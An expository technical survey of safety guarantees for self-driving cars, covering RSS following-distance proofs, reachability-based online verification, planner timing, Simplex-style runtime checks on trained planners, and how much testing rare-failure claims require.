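A simpler choice for E is a parked car. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) gives the examples of a car park and an emergency lane, where a stationary car isn't responsible if somebody hits it. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is harder to justify. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) proves recursive feasibility assuming that a suitable set exists, but acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how to satisfy that assumption on a real road.

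A proof that a solution exists doesn't show that the solver will find it in time. The stochastic MPC method therefore keeps a safe sequence of controls in memory. The method's guarantee depends on surrounding vehicles obeying the traffic rules it assumes.

### The following distance in RSS

When one car follows another, the check depends on a single distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives it for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's rules for a car that should never cause a crash. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it.

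Suppose the leader, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind is travelling at v and needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it accelerates at a during that time, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b or more, which takes at most another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The leader stops after w²/(2B). The follower therefore needs a gap of

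d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as b is smaller than B. Once the two speeds are equal, the leader loses speed faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124.0 metres while braking, and the leader covers 56.3 metres. The required gap is therefore about 83 metres, compared with 60 metres under a two-second rule of thumb.

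The follower can't know how hard the leader can brake, so someone has to choose a value for B. The table shows the required gap for several choices of B, with the other values unchanged.

| Leader's hardest braking | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² | Own braking 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 42 m | 21 m |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 53 m | 32 m |
| Stops instantly | 139 m | 98 m | 77 m |

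If an assumption fails, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though one may not happen. For example, if engineers assume the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10, a follower 83 metres behind is 11 metres too close. In the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). If it held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would stop about 0.7 metres short of the leader.

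A higher value of B covers more real cars but requires a longer gap. With no limit on B, the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, since the mathematics gives the right distance for each value of B but can't be used to decide whether that distance should be 83 or 94 metres.

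### The proof behind the rule

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and after that it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of *d*, this can't end in a collision with the leader. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a crash and the next starts from a safe gap, so the proof extends by induction to a drive of any length.

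When several vehicles are nearby, the car computes a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to produce a version of this proof that a computer can check. Their central step is to show that, throughout the drive, the point where the follower would stop by braking at b never lies beyond the point where the leader would stop by braking at B. They also proved that d is the smallest safe distance, since with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

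The proof about the cruise control network covered five seconds of driving, narrow ranges of speed, and a single braking command for the leader. This proof has no time limit and leaves the speeds and braking limits as symbols, so it holds for any values that meet its conditions. The rule is short, and its designers chose its definitions so that the induction would work. But the rule also decides much less, leaving almost every choice about how to drive to another planner.

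### Objections to RSS

The most practical objection is that engineers don't know how hard each car can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that braking depends on the road's surface, slope and curvature, and on the tyres and the temperature of the brakes. They computed the required gap with both cars at 25 m/s. If the follower can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the leader at 0.7 to 1.0 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the gap is 695 metres, and a car that always kept that distance would be useless on dry roads.

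Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving that the rule holds for the worst values in each. The car then picks the region that matches its surroundings. They accept that this choice remains uncertain. If the car picks "dry" just before a patch of ice, the proof for that region is still valid but doesn't cover the icy road. I think this is still an improvement in practice, since engineers can test how well a car recognises ice, but the overall guarantee is only probabilistic.

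The same paper found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² but the leader only at 4 m/s². The follower would stop far sooner, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But during the follower's half-second response time, the leader is already slowing and the follower may still be accelerating, and the cars would touch unless they started about 2.4 metres apart. The original proof isn't wrong, because it explicitly assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, but an engineer could easily use the formula for a car behind a heavy lorry, where that assumption fails. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected version. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported their work.

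Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that other people follow common-sense rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already argued that a car prepared for anything would have to stay in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour alone. The objection also applies to Pek and Althoff's own method, which assumes that others drive legally, although their software can drop that assumption for a driver who has broken a rule. *Vision Zero* (2019) states that Mobileye's stronger promise, of no crashes at all, holds only if everyone complies with RSS.

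Avoiding blame may also not be the right target. Mobileye aims for zero crashes caused by the driving policy and argues that a safer policy isn't always a better one, since a car that crawled past every row of parked vehicles would block the street. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but a car could meet the target and still be hit more often than one driven by a human who anticipates other people's mistakes. RSS partly addresses this with a rule that the car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

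*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that nobody had put the RSS rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. Strauss and Mitsch have since done this for cars in the same lane, including cars that approach head-on. They leave sideways movement to future work, so their proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in.

### Checking a plan against every legal movement

RSS condenses the worst case into a few formulas. The alternative is to compute, in every cycle, all the places that other road users could legally reach. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a test of an early version on a car at Carnegie Mellon. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. Its goal is legal safety,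 meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules.

Reachable sets grow quickly. A car at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second. After three seconds the stretch is more than 42 metres long, if no speed limit applies. Checking full ten-second plans would reject almost all of them in traffic. The software therefore checks only the first part of the plan, plus an emergency manoeuvre, and relies on the induction for the rest.

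In Pek and Althoff's method, the software predicts the sets, then finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still reach safety. From there it plans to brake, or to swerve into the next lane if braking isn't enough. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, typically far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop.

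The software treats road users as simpler objects that can move more freely than real ones. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, this makes the sets quicker to compute and ensures that any error makes them too large, so they still contain every position a real car or pedestrian could reach.

The 2020 study used virtual tests built from drives recorded in Munich, with a time horizon of three to six seconds for the software. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

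Pek and Althoff's companion paper reports 127 test drives in a BMW. In one, a deliberately bad planner drove at random speeds, weaving towards a foam car, and the safety software stopped the BMW just short of it. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian with simulated movement. The checks in the three published examples took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds.

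To find out how often such software would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers also recorded four human drives on a 17 km route and ran the check on the driver's inputs afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and would have switched to the emergency manoeuvre in the other 101. The researchers judged 47 of these interventions to be justified, including 26 where the human was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, including 33 where the software lacked a right-of-way rule and 14 where the solver failed to find a manoeuvre.

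An intervention rate of 1.64% is encouraging for software that accounts for every legal movement. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. But a human was driving, so the study doesn't show how traffic would have responded to the extra braking.

Later work applies the method more widely. Koschi and Althoff (2020) add "phantom" vehicles in places the sensors can't see, so that a car turning left allows for traffic hidden behind a van. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check decisions made by a language model.

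These checks are fast because they are specialised. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes a general tool that took 64 seconds to prove one planned trajectory safe among six other vehicles. That is too slow for checking plans during a drive, though acceptable beforehand.

### When the answer is late

A proof that an algorithm gives the right answer often doesn't establish how long it will take. For an online planner, engineers also have to show that it will finish by its deadline, or that the car is safe if it doesn't.

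Convergence means that a solver gets ever closer to a solution as it repeats its calculation. Suppose each repetition reduces the error by 10% in one scene and by 1% in another. To reduce an error of 10 metres to a centimetre, the solver needs 66 repetitions in the first scene and 688 in the second. At 0.1 milliseconds per repetition, that takes about 7 and 69 milliseconds. The solver converges in both scenes, but a car that replans every 50 milliseconds gets the answer in time only in the first.

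Engineers can make the planner's computation time more predictable by giving it an easier problem. Pek and Althoff split the emergency manoeuvre into lengthways and sideways motion, which gives two convex problems in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. They exclude trained networks from this part of the system because they want it to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit.

Engineers also need the worst-case execution time, the longest the program could take on the car's processor for any permitted input. It depends on the algorithm, memory delays and other programs running at the same time. Pek and Althoff report averages of 20.1 milliseconds for the prediction and 16.1 milliseconds for the emergency planner, but these averages don't rule out a cycle that takes 60 milliseconds.

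Limiting the number of iterations makes it easier to prove a bound on the solver's running time. If each iteration takes at most 0.1 milliseconds and the solver stops after 300, it finishes within 30 milliseconds. The solver may reach the limit before it finishes the plan, so the car has to check an unfinished plan before using it, unless the algorithm always has a valid answer ready.

The stored fallback covers the remaining cases, provided the car starts it on time. In the example with the stalled lorry, the car had to begin braking after 10 metres. If it had waited another quarter of a second for the planner's answer, it would have hit the lorry at about 5 m/s. The software must therefore start the fallback at the deadline by default. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explicitly assumes a reliable planning frequency in its proof by induction.

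With this arrangement, a solver failure can make the ride less comfortable but not less safe, because the car still has a verified manoeuvre to follow. The 14 solver failures in the BMW study would have caused unnecessary braking. The timing proof then has to cover only the check, the switch to the fallback and the controller that carries out the fallback.

A plain network of fixed size avoids most of these obligations. It does the same arithmetic for every input, so there is no convergence to prove and no iteration limit to choose. Engineers still have to bound its running time on the actual processor, and models that generate reasoning of varying length lose much of this advantage. Even when a network always produces a trajectory on time, that trajectory can still lead to a collision.

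### The algorithm and its code

The RSS proof applies to a formula and doesn't show that the car's program implements it correctly. Suppose a programmer forgets that the follower may speed up during its response time and writes v² where the formula has (v + aρ)². At 30 m/s the program then computes a following distance of 72 metres instead of 83, so the car drives 11 metres too close even though the proof is correct.

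Strauss and Mitsch tried to close this gap. They started from a model that allows any acceleration within the RSS limits, and showed how to prove that a specific controller does only what the model allows. They then proved that their translation into Python preserves the model's behaviour, so the safety proof also applies to the code. The proof still treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, which they suggest fixing with interval arithmetic.

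They also generated monitors, small formulas that compare what the car does with what the model allows. In a simulated test, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long and caused a collision. The monitor raised an alarm at the moment of the mistake, when braking would still have prevented the crash.

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* describes prototype modules with only a few thousand lines of code, which Pek, Koschi and Althoff consider small enough for tools that prove code correct. Their design also keeps the verified manoeuvre in a separate backup memory, so that the car can carry it out even if the computer running the safety software fails. A proof about the algorithm would still not reveal problems caused by numerical instability or by the way data passes between two programming languages, which Pek and Althoff think probably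 caused their solver failures.

A monitor can also check the physics by comparing the car's measured motion with the equations used in the proof, as Fulton and Platzer describe in *Safe AI for CPS*. If the brakes produce 3 m/s² and the model's minimum is 4, the monitor can detect the mismatch. The guarantee no longer holds by then, but the car can respond by driving more cautiously.

### When the scene state is wrong

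Both kinds of proof take the scene state as given. If perception software reports the leader's speed as 30 m/s when it is 25, the formula then gives a required gap of 83 metres, and the code computes this correctly, but the car needs about 100. If the software misses the leader altogether, there is no gap to check, and the car may accelerate into the leader even though every proof still holds.

Engineers can allow for errors of known size. If the measured speed of the vehicle ahead may be wrong by 1 m/s and the gap by 2 metres, the car can assume the worst case for both and stay 89 metres back. The proof then holds again for any error within those limits. This doesn't help if the car fails to detect a vehicle, and Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

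Some inputs must be estimated because no sensor measures them directly. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a trained model that estimates how well the leader's tyres grip the road. If its estimate is too low, the planner underestimates how hard the leader can brake, and the car follows too closely. An estimate of 8 m/s² for a leader that can brake at 10 m/s² would produce the same 11-metre shortfall as a badly chosen value of B. Unlike the error in B, this one could change from one second to the next.

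## Checking a trained planner's proposals during the drive

The proof that a car follows only checked plans or their fallbacks doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a trained network with billions of parameters. The network proposes a trajectory, and a separate runtime check accepts, rejects or replaces it before the car follows it. Developers use this design to combine learned driving with written safety rules.

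### One checking cycle

An early example on public roads came from Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a network trained on 300 hours of human driving and a small set of written rules that check its output. In the braking example, where a car at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a leader that starts to slow, a cycle could run like this:

1. The network proposes holding 20 m/s for the next four seconds.
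2. Software simulates both cars over those four seconds. If it predicts that the leader will keep braking at 3 m/s², the gap after t seconds is 30 − 1.5t² metres.
3. A rule requires a gap of at least one second's travel, which is 20 metres at this speed. The predicted gap falls below 20 metres after 2.6 seconds, so the proposal fails.
4. The software generates its own trajectories. One holds the current speed and fails the same test. Another brakes at 3 m/s² to keep its distance, and a third makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Both of these pass.
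5. The car follows the passing trajectory that is closest to the network's proposal, which is the one that brakes at 3 m/s².

SafetyNet also rejects trajectories that the car can't physically follow, that leave the road, or that break the rules on red lights, stop signs and right of way. If a proposal passes every test, the car follows it unchanged.

### The Simplex architecture

This design comes from Simplex, an architecture that pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. Computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

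*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list without adding, removing or changing any item, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, no matter how the fast sorting is done.

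A program can't confirm that a trajectory is the right one in the way it can confirm that a list is in order. For controllers, Sha therefore proposes a weaker test, which rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where it remains stable. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha argues that the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the older laws can handle.

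If a car's backup can only brake in its lane, the check has to switch to the backup while braking can still prevent a crash. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design this switching rule separately for each system.

### Filtering, ranking, projection and switching

A runtime check can handle a bad proposal in several ways. Suppose commands run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the rules currently allow nothing above −0.3. The network ranks 0.2 first, −0.1 second and −0.6 third.

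| Method | What the component does | Command sent to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discards proposals that break a rule and takes the network's best remaining choice | −0.6 |
| Ranking | Scores every proposal and takes the highest | Any of the three, depending on the scores |
| Projection | Moves the first choice to the nearest allowed command | −0.3 |
| Switching | Hands control to a backup controller | The backup's command, perhaps −1 |

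Ranking alone doesn't guarantee that the selected proposal follows the rules, because a proposal that breaks one can still have the highest score. If breaking a rule disqualifies a proposal, the ranker also works as a filter. A filter needs a fallback for when every proposal fails. Projection stays closest to the network's proposal, but the nearest allowed motion isn't always sensible. If the network proposes overtaking a van and the rules forbid entering the oncoming lane, projection might leave the car stopped at an angle behind the van.

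Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, apply projection to a trained network called TransFuser v6 (TFv6). Their guard has five written rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast cornering. Each rule limits one control. If x₀ is the network's command, the guard solves

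minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² over all commands x within the limits

Because each rule limits either the steering or the throttle and brake, the check only has to cut each control back to its tightest limit. An engineer can later see which rule imposed that limit.

The red-light rule first calculates the highest speed at which the car could still stop before the line, √(2bd), where b is the braking rate and d is the distance to the line. With b = 4 m/s² and d = 20 metres, this is about 12.65 m/s, so a car at 15 m/s is about 2.35 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a constant, say 5 m/s, and allows no command above the negative of the result, here −0.47.

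A car at exactly 12.6 m/s gets a limit of zero, so it may coast, even though it must immediately start braking at 4 m/s² to stop at the line. The rule therefore depends on safety margins in the distance and the braking rate.

### What the check guarantees

The check guarantees that the network's errors won't make the car break the rule, provided the scene state, the assumptions, the rule and the fallback are all sound. This would hold even if the proposals were random, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. The scene state has to include everything the rule refers to, with errors no larger than the rule allows for. The car and other road users have to move as assumed, and obeying the rule has to prevent the accident in question. An allowed fallback has to be ready whenever the car needs it.

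Sha also requires that faults in the complex part of the software not corrupt the check or the backup, and that the backup run on time and keep working despite those faults.

Passing a runtime check doesn't show that a proposal is comfortable, makes progress or avoids hazards that the check leaves out. For example, a network that always proposes to stay parked passes every collision test. A rule about distance to vehicles doesn't protect against a mattress on the road. According to the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing runtime filters focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They don't show whether the car can still complete its trip.

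### Designs at Mobileye, Aurora, Nvidia and Waymo

These companies' designs differ in how much the final decision depends on training. *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (Shashua, 2018) describes Mobileye test cars whose driving policy learned an assertive, human-like style by reinforcement learning before the drive. A separate layer made the final decision by rejecting any action that broke the written RSS rules. Mobileye could therefore train the policy to be assertive without relying on training to make it cautious enough.

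Aurora's self-driving lorries use a learned ranking together with fixed rules, which Aurora calls invariants. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a system that generates many possible behaviours, excludes any that a lorry couldn't physically carry out, and ranks the rest with a score learned mainly from expert drivers. One invariant is never leaving the roadway. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as another example.

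Bagnell considers these rules most useful where training data are scarce, as with wrong-way traffic on a motorway. The rules require perception output that engineers can interpret, because engineers can write a rule about leaving the roadway only if the system represents the roadway explicitly.

At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, Matt Cragun of Nvidia described a system that runs two complete planners, a classical stack and a reasoning stack. Each produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Nvidia calls the classical stack safety-certified and also offers rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. The arbitration layer can guarantee that the car obeys a rule only if it vetoes trajectories that break the rule, rather than just picking the one with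 the better score, and always has an acceptable alternative.

Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop", which implies that it can veto a trajectory. But Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a classical check.

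If training supplies only the inputs and written code compares them with a limit, engineers can prove that the code enforces the limit on those inputs. If a network decides whether to accept the planner's proposal, engineers have to show that this second network is reliable. In DriveReferee's tests, a trained judge and a written rule scored almost the same, but engineers could read only the rule.

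### Fewer collisions, slower driving

Researchers have tested several systems with and without their checks. The older examples are SafetyNet and Lab2Car. Lab2Car turns a rough plan into limits on how far left, right, forward or back the car may be at each moment, and model predictive control then finds a smooth trajectory within those limits. The more recent examples are *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds a written check to existing driving networks, and the guard for TFv6.

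The table shows results from simulation. The Lab2Car row uses Urban Driver, one of the imitation networks from the 2023 nuPlan comparison.

| System | Collisions without the check | Collisions with it | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | 91.5 per 1,000 miles | 4.6 | Overly passive driving up 29.5% |
| *Lab2Car* | 0.057 per 30-second scenario | 0.008 | Distance down from 215 to 136 metres |
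| Guard for TFv6 | Pedestrians hit on 6.3% of routes | 3.0% | Timeouts up 5 to 8 percentage points |
| *AutoAgent0*, check only | 0.445 per route | 0.095 | Successful routes down from 63.4% to 60.0% |

The checks at least halved collisions in every case, but the cars also made less progress. SafetyNet still had a collision every 217 miles, far too many for a car without a safety driver, though its simulator counts passing within 5 cm of an object or the road edge as a collision. With the check in place, collisions stayed low even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, as one would expect if the check doesn't depend on the network's quality.

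In more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers, SafetyNet's fallback was in control 7.9% of the time. In Lab2Car's much shorter track tests, the safety driver took over twice within 264 metres when the wrapper ignored other vehicles, but there were no such takeovers in about 3 km when it accounted for them.

Lab2Car lost some progress because its requirements could conflict, for example when the plan sped up but the car had to brake for an obstacle. When the team dropped the requirement to match the plan's timing, the distance travelled rose from 136 to 183 metres, but collisions also rose from 0.008 to 0.019 per scenario.

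A check can improve overall results where the network often fails. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator that stages each hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. With the guard, TFv6's success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on unfamiliar routes but fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on familiar ones. The team took the scores without the guard from a public leaderboard instead of running those tests itself, so the one-point difference may not be due to the guard.

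The network and the quality of the check also affect the result. In *AutoAgent0*, an RSS check reduced a network's success rate on Fail2Drive from 63.8% to 55.6%, and a filter that used model predictive control to adjust only the car's speed reduced it to 48.8%. Both methods could replace a trajectory only with one with a higher overall score, so the comparison didn't test RSS as a strict veto.

### When the check relies on the same perception

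If perception misses a cyclist, the network may plan a path through the cyclist, and a check that uses the same scene state will accept it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component gives little protection from faults that affect both copies. Two components that use different algorithms or sensors share fewer faults.

Waymo's two layers may not be fully independent, because in 2025 the company described a single foundation model that generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. Missed construction zones may have contributed to Waymo's closed-lane incidents in May 2026. A trajectory check can't enforce a closure that is missing from the scene state.

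Mobileye planned to build two separate perception systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Shashua calculated that if each failed once in about 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. This result depends heavily on independence. If 1% of each system's failures had a cause that also disabled the other, both would fail about once in 3 million hours. When the Jerusalem tests began, the cars had only the camera system.

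A second source of information helped in the Fail2Drive tests. TFv6 treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard braked because its radar rule reacts to any solid object. *AutoAgent0* used a separate detector to correct the scene state, which raised the success rate from 60.0% to 74.0%.

With manoeuvre planning also added, the system succeeded on 83.4% of routes, and on 90.3% when it received the simulator's true scene state. Even with the true scene state, it had 0.110 collisions per route, so perception wasn't the only remaining problem. The check in *AutoAgent0* accepts trajectories that score above a threshold and doesn't account for every legal movement by other road users.

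### Missing fallbacks and conflicting rules

SafetyNet describes a failure in simulation that perfect perception wouldn't necessarily have prevented. The check accepted a trajectory that took the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback couldn't keep a comfortable distance from it. The check tested whether the proposal itself was acceptable but, unlike Pek and Althoff's method, didn't require a good fallback at the end of each accepted stretch.

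Many fallbacks stop the car, which isn't safe everywhere. When TFv6 planned to enter the oncoming lane, its guard couldn't propose a better route, so it stopped the car. In the simulator, this counted as a timeout. On a real road, a stationary car might be in danger or block an ambulance.

*AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model to get the car moving again. The model selects a manoeuvre, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, and the written check tests it before the car moves. This raised the success rate from 74.0% to 83.4%, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Choosing manoeuvres at random led to 0.210 collisions per route and slightly fewer successes than the plain fallback. The vision-language model takes seconds to respond, so the car needs a simpler fallback in the meantime.

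Rules can also conflict. The guard for TFv6 always applies the strictest limit, as RSS does, so engineers couldn't simply add a rule against stopping on a railway crossing. A similar conflict led to Waymo's school-bus failures in 2025.

### Driving on after an intervention

Interventions also put the car in situations that are rare in the network's training data. Suppose the check stops a car halfway through a left turn. Few human drivers in the recordings will have stopped there, so the network may propose a poor way to continue. In imitation learning, a network's own small errors cause the same distribution shift.

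A network can get stuck after an intervention. On the Lab2Car test track, Urban Driver repeatedly proposed staying still after the car had stopped. The developers say the wrapper didn't cause this problem but couldn't solve it, and they kept the combination of Urban Driver and the wrapper off public roads. In *AutoAgent0*, the version with only a conservative fallback intervened 54 times per kilometre. With manoeuvre planning, the figure fell to 20, which suggests the network had often repeated proposals that the check had already rejected.

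Researchers are trying to reduce the problem during both training and driving. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a robotics paper, proposes training a network on more varied demonstrations so that it can cope with the changes a safety filter makes. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes brief corrections that return the car to states its original policy can handle. In one nuPlan scenario, the policy then drove to the end without further help, but one scenario is very limited evidence.

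The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches back once the vehicle is safe and stable. If the network still hasn't detected the obstacle, it may repeat its mistake, and the car could alternate between accelerating and braking.

### The cost of false alarms

A car that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly rejecting a safe proposal, the car averages 0.36 false interventions an hour, or about one every three hours. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recalls, would make about 16,000 false interventions a day if each car drove for ten hours. Many might be barely noticeable, but unnecessary hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash.

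*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) gives an example target of one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. At ten checks a second, that allows about one error in 360 million checks, which is 3,600 times lower than the rate in the calculation above. In the BMW study, by contrast, the check raised false alarms in almost 1% of situations.

Engineers could require two rejections in a row before the car intervenes. If errors were independent and occurred once in 100,000 checks, the car would then intervene wrongly only about once in 280,000 hours. In practice, the same shadow or misplaced object often affects several consecutive checks, so the improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for the second rejection would also delay every necessary intervention by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels two metres.

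### The case against hand-written checks

Developers of end-to-end systems object that written rules can't capture good driving. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI, said that "codifying human values was really difficult" for the company. Niendorf and Agon, who worked on the same Woven Planet programme as SafetyNet, argue in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (2021) that hand-written rules may limit how quickly developers can improve a system and expand its use. They still kept a small rule layer, for instance to keep the car a minimum distance from a red light.

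Such a layer is worth keeping because, as Vitelli and colleagues point out, a rule against collisions takes far less engineering to write than a cost function that balances comfort, safety and progress as a person would. But engineers may need judgment to decide when even a simple rule should not apply. A ban on crossing a solid line, for example, would trap the car behind a broken-down lorry unless they defined an exception.

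Urmson expects developers who start with a pure end-to-end network to end up adding rules, because a network that copies human drivers will learn to roll through stop signs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Urmson's company and Waymo both sell the alternative, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. Still, Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC told the Japanese summit that combining written rules with end-to-end AI had become mainstream.

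The stronger argument against these checks is that their relative value falls as networks improve. Suppose a network makes one dangerous proposal every ten hours, and the check catches it but also makes 0.36 false interventions an hour. The check then makes about 3.6 false interventions for each useful one. If better training reduces dangerous proposals to one every 10,000 hours and the check stays the same, the ratio rises to 3,600 to one.

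At that point the check could cause more crashes than it prevents, unless engineers improved it too. To justify removing it, they would have to compare the crashes it causes with those it prevents, and both might be too rare to measure without a vast amount of driving.

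## What testing must show when proof is unavailable

Engineers can calculate how much driving it takes to measure a rare failure. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and each failure is independent of the others. The probability of driving n hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which falls to about 5% when λn = 3. After n clean hours, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that

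failure rate < 3/n

A thousand hours of driving without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one in about 330 hours. To show that the rate is below one per billion hours, the cars need to drive about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recalls, would take 183 years to do this if each car drove ten hours a day.

Mobileye's target for sensing errors likely to kill someone was one per billion hours. Shashua described this as 1,000 times better than human driving, which implies that human drivers make about one such error per million hours. The same fleet could show in 67 days that a system matches the human rate.

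A system whose true rate is exactly one failure per billion hours meets the target but will probably not pass the test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. A system that fails one-tenth as often has a 74% chance. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

Engineers can learn faster from near misses, which are more common than crashes. A European Commission paper, summarised by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. That distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a fleet that keeps longer gaps won't necessarily have fewer crashes of every kind, so engineers still have to establish how the indicator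 relates to the failure they care about.

The 3/n calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. A company that updates its software every month never gets three billion hours on one version, so it has to decide how much of the evidence from earlier versions still applies.

### Why evidence about a planner ages faster

Mobileye argues that developers should treat perception and planning differently. Perception has a right answer, because there either is or isn't a car ahead. Engineers can run a new version on old recordings and count its mistakes, and Mobileye can draw on billions of miles from customers' driver-assistance systems. A planner's decision has no such answer, since two people with the same view of an intersection may disagree about whether the car should yield. What happens next also depends partly on what the car does.

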